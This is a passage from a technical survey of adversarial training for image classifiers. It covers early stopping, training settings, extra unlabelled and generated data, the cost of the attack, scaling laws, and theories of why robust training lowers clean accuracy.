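The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues found that point without using the test set by attacking 1,000 training images they had held back. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the point with the test set. They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images. The best of these reached 51.2% when training ran to the end, and none added more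 than 0.4 points when combined with early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images helped much, raising the highest robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Early stopping also explained much of the reported progress. TRADES's published accuracy was 56.6% under a 20-step attack, but its code stops training soon after the learning rate first drops. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then stopped ordinary adversarial training at its peak, using the same network type and attack, and reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements on Mądry and colleagues' method.

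That conclusion was slightly too strong. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, stopped every network early and tested it with AutoAttack's main attacks plus another strong attack. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy, compared with 50.8% for ordinary adversarial training, which varied by only about 0.2 points over ten runs. Ordinary training reached 51.8% when it used a slightly larger perturbation budget of 9.6/255 during training. TRADES therefore has a real but small advantage, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

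Gowal and colleagues also showed that a weak test can exaggerate such differences. A large network trained with MART, another popular variant, had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under the stronger attacks.

### Basic settings can matter more than methods

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings of 21 published methods and found little consistency. The number of passes through the data ranged from 30 to 300, and only two methods stopped training early. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update to discourage the network from fitting the training data too closely. Thirteen methods used one of the two lower values.

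Pang and colleagues then varied the weight decay while keeping the network and the rest of the training fixed. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Weight decay | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.4% | not tested |
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

Raising the setting from the middle value to the highest adds about three points of robust accuracy with either method, while switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES adds about two. If a researcher tests a new method at 0.0005 and compares it with Mądry and colleagues' published network, which used 0.0002, the gain from the higher setting is wrongly attributed to the new method. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since for ordinary adversarial training it stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three values.

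Other settings had large effects too. On a smaller network, replacing the usual training algorithm with Adam, a common alternative, reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. On a larger network, using batches of 512 images instead of 128 reduced accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points, but raising the learning rate in proportion reversed most of the drop.

Some methods stop the attack on a training image soon after it succeeds. This raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under PGD by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, by about two points.

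Pang and colleagues warned that their preferred settings might not suit other datasets. They mainly argued that researchers should compare methods under the same settings, which is often impossible with accuracy figures published before 2021.

### Network size, activation functions and weight averaging

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out how much adversarial training could raise robust accuracy without a new method. Their baseline network had 28 layers and 36 million parameters.

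Larger networks were more robust, and depth helped more than width. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one by almost a point of robust accuracy with about the same training time, five hours. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input before passing it on, also made a difference. Most networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner. Switching to SiLU, a smooth alternative, added 0.8 points. Other smooth functions gave no consistent gain, although an earlier study on ImageNet had suggested that smoothness itself was the reason for the improvement.

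Weight averaging added 1.4 points, more than switching to TRADES did. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

With τ = 0.999, the copy θ′ is roughly an average over the last thousand updates. Training continues with θ, but the finished network uses θ′. Averaging also makes the stopping point less critical, because robust accuracy stays near its peak for about 25 passes.

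Gowal and colleagues reached 57.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, using TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and a network of 267 million parameters. The previous best was 53.7%. A network the same size as the previous leader reached 56.9%, so most of the gain came from the training rather than the larger network.

Gowal and colleagues also tested different losses for the attack used in training. One was the margin loss, which is the gap between the score of the best wrong class and that of the true class, and which often makes an attack stronger at test time. When they trained against it, accuracy looked higher under PGD (54.7%) but fell to 48.8% under the stronger attacks, because the network's gradients had become masked, as happens in one-step training.

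### Extra images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested in practice whether extra images without labels improve robustness, as theory suggests. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, so suitable unlabelled images were available. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. Use it to pick the 50,000 most likely images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that are close to a test image.
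2. Train a second classifier on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
3. Use the second classifier to label the 500,000 new images.
4. Train a new network adversarially on the original and new images together.

The resulting network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, about seven points more than TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for TRADES. Standard training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra data helps robustness only when the training is adversarial. Gowal and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same network and training method, and the new images raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%.

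To find out how much the missing labels matter, Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. They trained one network with these labels and another with guessed ones, at a budget of 4/255:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with guessed labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

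Nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

Carmon and colleagues also checked the gain with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. A decisive enough vote guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation within a given budget can change the answer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Gradient masking cannot produce this gain, because the guarantee doesn't depend on any attack failing.

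Extra images have to resemble the original training images to raise robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues measured 57.3% robust accuracy with 200,000 extra images and 59.1% with 500,000. With a million, it fell slightly to 58.9%, probably because the images picked later were less likely to belong to any of the ten classes.

### Mixing and cutting up the training images

Researchers can also vary the images they already have. On CIFAR-10, they usually shift each image by a few pixels at random. Stronger methods include MixUp, which blends two images, Cutout, which blanks out a patch, and CutMix, which replaces a patch with part of another image. All three improve standard training, but Rice and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and others had found that such methods brought little or no improvement to adversarial training.

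*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that CutMix raises robust accuracy if the trainer also averages the weights. CutMix alone prevented robust overfitting but did not raise peak robust accuracy. Preventing overfitting suits weight averaging, which works best when the networks it averages are all good and make different mistakes. With only small random shifts, robust accuracy falls late in training, so a long average includes worse networks. The paper also compared three networks from different points in one CutMix run. Their total accuracy was about the same, but on the 10,000 test images, each network made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

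The gain was similar for networks of different sizes, all with weight averaging:

| Parameters | Small shifts | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| 186 million | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| 267 million | 57.2% | 60.1% |

Making the network more than seven times as large, with no other change, added about 2.7 points in either column of the table. CutMix added slightly more without increasing the number of parameters.

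MixUp added only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that blending destroys fine detail such as edges and textures, while cutting and pasting leaves it intact within each patch. As supporting evidence, they found that other alterations, such as inverting the colours, reduced robustness.

### Generated images

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) showed that images from a generative network can improve adversarial training, which is useful when no suitable collection of extra images exists. Adding images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 66.1% without any outside photographs. Before 2021, many researchers believed that generated images were too uniform to train better classifiers.

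Generated images usually enter the training as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate a large number of new images, from a million to several hundred million.
3. Give each image a label. Some generators take the class as an input, so the label is already known. Otherwise a classifier with standard training guesses it, as in Carmon and colleagues' method.
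4. Fill each batch with a mixture of real and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used one real image for every seven generated ones.
5. Attack every image in the batch with PGD, and update the weights as usual.

The generator has seen only the same 50,000 training images as the classifier, so generated images probably help by making those training images harder to memorise. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the training loss of a network trained without generated images approached zero in the last few passes through the data. Adding more generated images lowered accuracy on the training data and raised it on the test data. With a newer diffusion model and a large network, this approach reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a network trained only on generated images.

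### What the attack costs, and cheaper training

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out why adversarial training is so slow. A forward pass through the network counts as one unit of computation. A standard update takes about three units, one forward and two backward. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, each update takes about 27:

- Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the image, which costs two units. Ten steps cost 20.
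- The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which costs one.
- The final update processes both the clean and the attacked image, which costs six.

An update is therefore about nine times as expensive as in standard training. Two cheaper methods are free adversarial training and Wong and colleagues' one-step method, known as fast adversarial training. Pang and colleagues retrained both on the same type of network as their ordinary adversarial training, with the best weight decay:

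| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| Free adversarial training | 88.2% | 45.7% |
| Fast adversarial training | 82.9% | 44.1% |

The methods that used less compute lost six to eight points of robust accuracy. They also made far fewer passes through the data, 24 and 15 instead of 110, so the weaker attack may not be the only cause.

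Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden collapse of robust accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked in one-step training. It is separate from robust overfitting, which lowers accuracy by several points over many passes through the training data.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied what a collapsed network has learned. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller perturbation did more harm than a larger one. The network had learned to classify images at the distance from the original where the training attack always placed them, but not images between the original and that distance.

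They also found an early warning sign that takes almost no extra computation to check. One-step training already computes one gradient at the starting image, to build the attack, and another at the attacked image, to update the weights. The trainer can extend the second calculation back to the pixels and check whether the two gradients point the same way. In one run, their agreement began to drop around batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure of local linearity dropped at the same time but takes extra computation.

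The same two gradients can set the size of the attack step. Suppose that the loss rises along the attack direction, but that after a step of length α its slope has fallen to a fraction v of the initial slope. If the loss follows a parabola, it peaks at a distance of

α / (1 − v)

The peak is five steps away when v = 0.8, so the attack can go further, but only 1.25 steps away when v = 0.2, so a longer step would overshoot it. The new method keeps a running average of v and picks each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated peak, with an upper limit. Teymourian and colleagues reported that this consistently prevented the collapse across datasets and networks without retuning, and matched or beat the robustness of earlier one-step methods. This makes one-step training more dependable, but does not show that it can replace the longer attacks used to train the most robust networks.

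### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 200 training runs to test whether large enough networks and enough images could solve the problem. They used eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. Each run used almost every image only once.

They also varied the quality of the images, mostly by giving the diffusion model fewer steps to remove noise. They measured quality by FID, a standard score for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, where 0 means no difference. Their generators' scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

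They fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and worse images raise it. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

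accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

The largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms of its predicted loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, the last being the floor. The total of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the 73.7% the network scored under AutoAttack. The floor is four-fifths of the predicted loss, so further scaling can remove only the remaining fifth. Doubling both the network and the dataset would quadruple the training compute and raise accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

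The law also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. A network less than a third the size of the previous leader, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with the leader's 70.7%.

With unlimited parameters and perfect generated images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, and accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is hundreds of millions of times as many as their largest network used, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

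This ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. None of the networks used to fit the formula came near 90%, so the figure assumes the formula holds far outside the tested range. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to the same experiments, and its floor of 0.52 corresponds to about 87%. With generators as good as the ones they had, the first formula puts the ceiling at only about 84%. The law also describes one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different floor. Later claims for CIFAR-10, such as Wang's 76.4% in 2026, are too far below the ceiling to test it.

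### Images that the attack really changes

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the error floor came from the test. A perturbation of 8/255 is supposed to leave an image's content unchanged, but this may not always be true for a 32-by-32 image. They showed three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The people then classified the clean versions as well.

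The three people classified an average of about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the perturbations misled people too. If they had classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The others no longer showed any clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

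The numbers are uncertain. All three participants belonged to the research team, and they never saw the attacked versions of the 7,371 images they were assumed to get right. The attack was also aimed at the network rather than at people, so the 90.5% figure does not measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them. The close match between this figure and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly coincidental.

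The basic finding is better supported, because other researchers have also fooled people with small perturbations, most easily with those computed on robust networks. The finding weakens the argument Bai and colleagues had cited about the distance between classes, because an altered image can look like a different class without matching another image in the dataset. Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 may therefore be impossible to remove without changing the test. But the invalid images account for only 727 of the network's 2,629 errors, and the other 1,902 are on attacked images that people or GPT-4 could recognise.

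The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten-step training attack but was still labeled "horse". They suggested removing such images from the training data too, but had not yet tested whether doing so makes a network more accurate.

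## Theories of why robust training lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. *VanillaBench* found that robust networks still had substantially lower clean accuracy when compared with standard networks of the same design. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is inherent. If it is, the data rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Otherwise the drop in accuracy comes from something researchers can change, such as the amount of data, the size of the network or the loss function.

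The drop in clean accuracy was unexpected because adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data, and adding such images usually improves clean accuracy.

### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training did improve clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST. With the full training sets it lowered clean accuracy, even when each batch also contained clean images. To explain this, they constructed a simple classification task in which the conflict is provable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

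x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1

The first feature is strong and, with p = 0.95, matches the label 95% of the time. The others are weak. If η = 3/√d and there are d = 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has input values, then η is about 0.054 and the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

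An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or about 0.11, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature and move their mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then points to the wrong class, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind escapes this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

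robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

A counting argument shows why. Take 10,000 examples of each class, and consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features have mean −η. Among clean inputs, these are the 500 members of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, 9,500 members of class +1 look the same. A classifier with 1% clean error can label at most 100 of the 500, or a fifth, as +1. Because it cannot tell the two groups apart, it also labels at most a fifth of the 9,500 as +1, and so gets at most 1,900 of them right. The other 500 attacked members of class +1 look like typical members of class −1, so labeling them correctly would cause even more clean errors. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

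More data cannot help, because the bound applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The training loss does determine which side of the trade-off a classifier ends up on. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a slightly larger η, a standard linear classifier has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy when trained on the ordinary loss, but accuracy p on both when trained on the adversarial loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* similarly proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training in its own model leaves the clean error a fixed amount above the minimum, even with unlimited data.

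Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment on real images, in which they trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 5 and 7. The standard classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. Standard training on only the pixels well correlated with the label also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

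Tsipras and colleagues considered the objection that people are both accurate and robust. They replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They also made a weaker claim, which does not require accuracy and robustness to conflict in the data. Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features, and adversarial training would then remove those features without replacing them.

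### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a training method. A network fails on an image under attack in one of two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, which counts towards the natural error. Or it may classify the clean image correctly while the boundary with another class lies within the attacker's reach, which counts towards the boundary error. No image can be in both groups, so

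robust error = natural error + boundary error

In tests with 20-step PGD, the network trained with TRADES made slightly more mistakes on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' network, with a natural error of 15.1% compared with 12.7%. It made far fewer mistakes on images near a boundary, with a boundary error of 28.3% compared with 40.3%, so its total robust error was lower, at 43.4% compared with 53.0%.

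Neither error is usable as a training loss, because both count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth upper bound. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of a score f(x) gives the network's answer. The product f(x)·y is positive when the answer is right, so an ordinary loss φ(f(x)·y) can stand in for the natural error. For the boundary error, the useful product is f(x)·f(x′), where x′ is the attacked image. It is negative when the attack has changed the answer. If φ is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, then

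boundary error ≤ average over x of [ max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′) / λ ) ]

for any positive λ. With φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)) and λ = 1, an image that scores 3 when clean and −1 under attack adds about 4.4 to this average. If the attack only reduces the score to 2, the image adds about 0.004. For networks with many classes, Zhang and colleagues used the same idea with the cross-entropy loss L, which gives the TRADES loss:

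L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' loss compares the output on the attacked image with the true label. Because the second TRADES term doesn't use labels, it also works on unlabelled images. The training attack has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because the difference is at its minimum at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

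Raising the weight 1/λ, which later papers usually write as β, pushes class boundaries further from the images but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used values of 1 and 6 in their main tests, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as the weight rose.

They proved that their bound on the robust error is the tightest possible that holds for every distribution. In a test on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, its two sides differed by less than 0.007. But the split is only an accounting identity. It does not show that a trade-off must exist, because it allows both errors to be zero at once.

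"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width ε that alternate between the two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can fool it on every one. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. The example differs from image classification, however, because the attacker moves the input into a stripe where the other label is correct, while perturbations of photographs are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged.

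### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could move a real image that far. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. They left three duplicate or very noisy images out of the SVHN figures and made similar exceptions for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with some of its classes merged into a few broad groups.

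| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Two perturbed images can coincide only if the originals are within twice the perturbation budget of each other. On all four datasets the distance is at least three times the budget, and on CIFAR-10 it is almost seven times.

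They then proved that separation of this kind is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. For an unaltered image, the value for the true class is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by r changes each value by at most 1, so the true class still has the smallest value, apart from a possible tie at exactly r. If r is half the CIFAR-10 distance, or 27/255, then an attack of 8/255 raises the true class's value to at most 0.30 and leaves the others at 1.70 or more.

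Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They noted that the task used by Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because Gaussian noise can put an example of either class anywhere. As a proof of concept, they built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets. How to train such networks with existing methods remained an open question.

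### What separation implies for learning

The proof requires the distance to every possible member of a class, but a learner has only the training set. If it uses distances to the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is robust on those images but may misclassify new ones. The table gives each test image's distance to images of other classes, but not whether an image of its own class is any closer. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions, and that any conclusion about the distributions requires assuming the data are representative.

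This assumption matters because data drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would be about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. That is some 35 times the budget of 0.11, a much wider margin than on CIFAR-10. Yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples in this task. The gap is wide because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one value, and among thousands of noisy values at least one nearly always differs a lot. The same is true of any two photographs, even of the same kind of object. A wide gap in a finite dataset therefore shows that some function classifies those images robustly, but not that one exists for the whole distribution.

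Even if the classes are separated, a robust classifier can be hard to learn. Schmidt and colleagues constructed tasks in which good robust classifiers exist but take many more examples to find than standard ones, and Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks in which finding them takes far more computation. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) assumes separated data and studies networks' limited expressive power as a possible obstacle.

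Yang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that learning is the main difficulty. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. The network had almost no trade-off on the training images, so most of its accuracy loss came from failing to generalize to new images.

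One attempt to narrow this gap used dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.4 points, and clean accuracy was still seven points below that of standard training.

### A loss that comes from limited data

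Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust training can increase clean error even when the extra training examples are all labeled correctly and the network can represent a perfectly accurate and robust predictor.

In the simplest case, the input has three values, and the predictor multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The true weights are 1, 0 and some third number. The training set has one example, (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest weights that do, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems. So it sets the first two weights to 0.

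Now add the example (1, 1, 0), which stands for the perturbed data. Its correct output is 1, so the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest weights that do so are ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has gone from exactly right to wrong. If the second input value varies much more than the first in ordinary data, the new error costs more than the learner gained. Suppose the average squares of the two values are 1 and 10, and the values are uncorrelated. The clean error then rises from 1 to

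1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75

In the general theorem, too, an extra example always lowers the clean error in the directions it gives information about, but it can raise the error in directions that the data still leave undetermined. This increase disappears when the training data cover every direction, because nothing is left to guess, or when all directions affect the clean error equally.

A second example shows how this could happen with local perturbations. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lie on a few of its steps. A model trained only on the original points fits a straight line through them, which is nearly right everywhere. If it must also fit small perturbations of those points, its curve has to flatten at each of those steps. The smoothest curve that does this has large errors on the steps with few data.

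If this explains the trade-off, more data should shrink it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adding labelled CIFAR-10 images narrowed the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw adversarial training go from helping clean accuracy to hurting it as the training set grew. Both results can hold if the gap first widens and then narrows. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens in a simple model with a weak attacker. With a strong attacker, whose perturbations change the correct label, the trade-off remains regardless of the amount of data.

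As a remedy, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed combining an ordinary loss with an adversarial one in robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method of training on extra images with guessed labels. In the staircase problem, the guessed labels keep the new curve near the straight line in the places where the learner would otherwise go wrong. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this removed most of the trade-off there. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off entirely, so that the clean error is no higher than with standard training and the robust error equals the clean error.

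On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images and a 20-step attack at 8/255, the trade-off became smaller but did not disappear:

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
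| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. The loss was 4.6 points when compared with a standard network that also used the extra images. With smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training had lower clean error than standard training at every size of labelled training set.

Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the image, training on the worst of ten random changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

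### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considered a case in which a robust and accurate classifier exists, but only outside the set of classifiers that the learner searches. In the first example, as in Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label slightly more often than not, here 51% of the time. With 40,000 values, their sum is about 800 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who changes every value by ½ can shift the sum by 20,000. A linear classifier can reduce this vulnerability by using fewer values, but it then makes more clean errors. Nakkiran proved that for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1,

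robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. Rounding the values first, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model, ends the trade-off. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, so no such step could help in their task.

The second example has no easy fix like rounding. The label is g(z), where z is a string of ones and zeros and g is a function that no fast program can compute. The input contains z and, as in Bubeck and colleagues' task, one extra number that reveals the label. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z, which takes exponentially long.

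Raghunathan and colleagues doubted that Nakkiran's explanation accounts for results on images, because networks are large enough to fit even random labels. But a network that can fit its training set may still be too small to represent a classifier that stays robust on new images, so their objection isn't conclusive. The observed gains from larger networks are consistent with Nakkiran's explanation.

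Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, examined the opposite extreme, in which the learner may choose any classifier. They compared the boundary that adversarial training would produce with the boundary that minimizes clean error. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the best clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. Robust training therefore lowers clean accuracy by less as the budget ε shrinks.

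The result of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Morris and colleagues require the data to have a continuous density, which rules out a feature that is always +1 or −1. Their result also applies to a small perturbation budget on a fixed distribution, whereas Tsipras and colleagues chose a budget twice the size of the weak signal.

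For a finite training set, the guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the perturbation budget. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, that number has nearly 7,000 digits. Their theorem supports the view that the trade-off would be small with unlimited data and flexibility, but it gives no guarantee for networks that people can train.

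### The definition of robust error

The loss function may cause part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual robust loss can penalise a model that is exactly right. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 90%, and that for a slightly altered version it is 60%. The usual loss uses 90% as the target for both images, so it penalises a model that correctly outputs 60% for the altered one. Training therefore favours models whose outputs change less between similar images than the true probabilities do.

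Their alternative, called SCORE, compares the output on each altered image x′ with the truth about that same image. If p is the true distribution over labels, q is the model's and D measures the difference between them, the two losses are

usual: average over x of [ max over x′ of D( p(x), q(x′) ) ]

SCORE: average over x of [ max over x′ of D( p(x′), q(x′) ) ]

Unlike the usual loss, SCORE is always zero for a model that matches the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, a small network learned the wrong probabilities when trained on the usual loss, but came close to the right ones with SCORE.

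Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE is not directly usable there. But if D is a proper distance, the triangle inequality ties the two losses together:

| usual − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual + C

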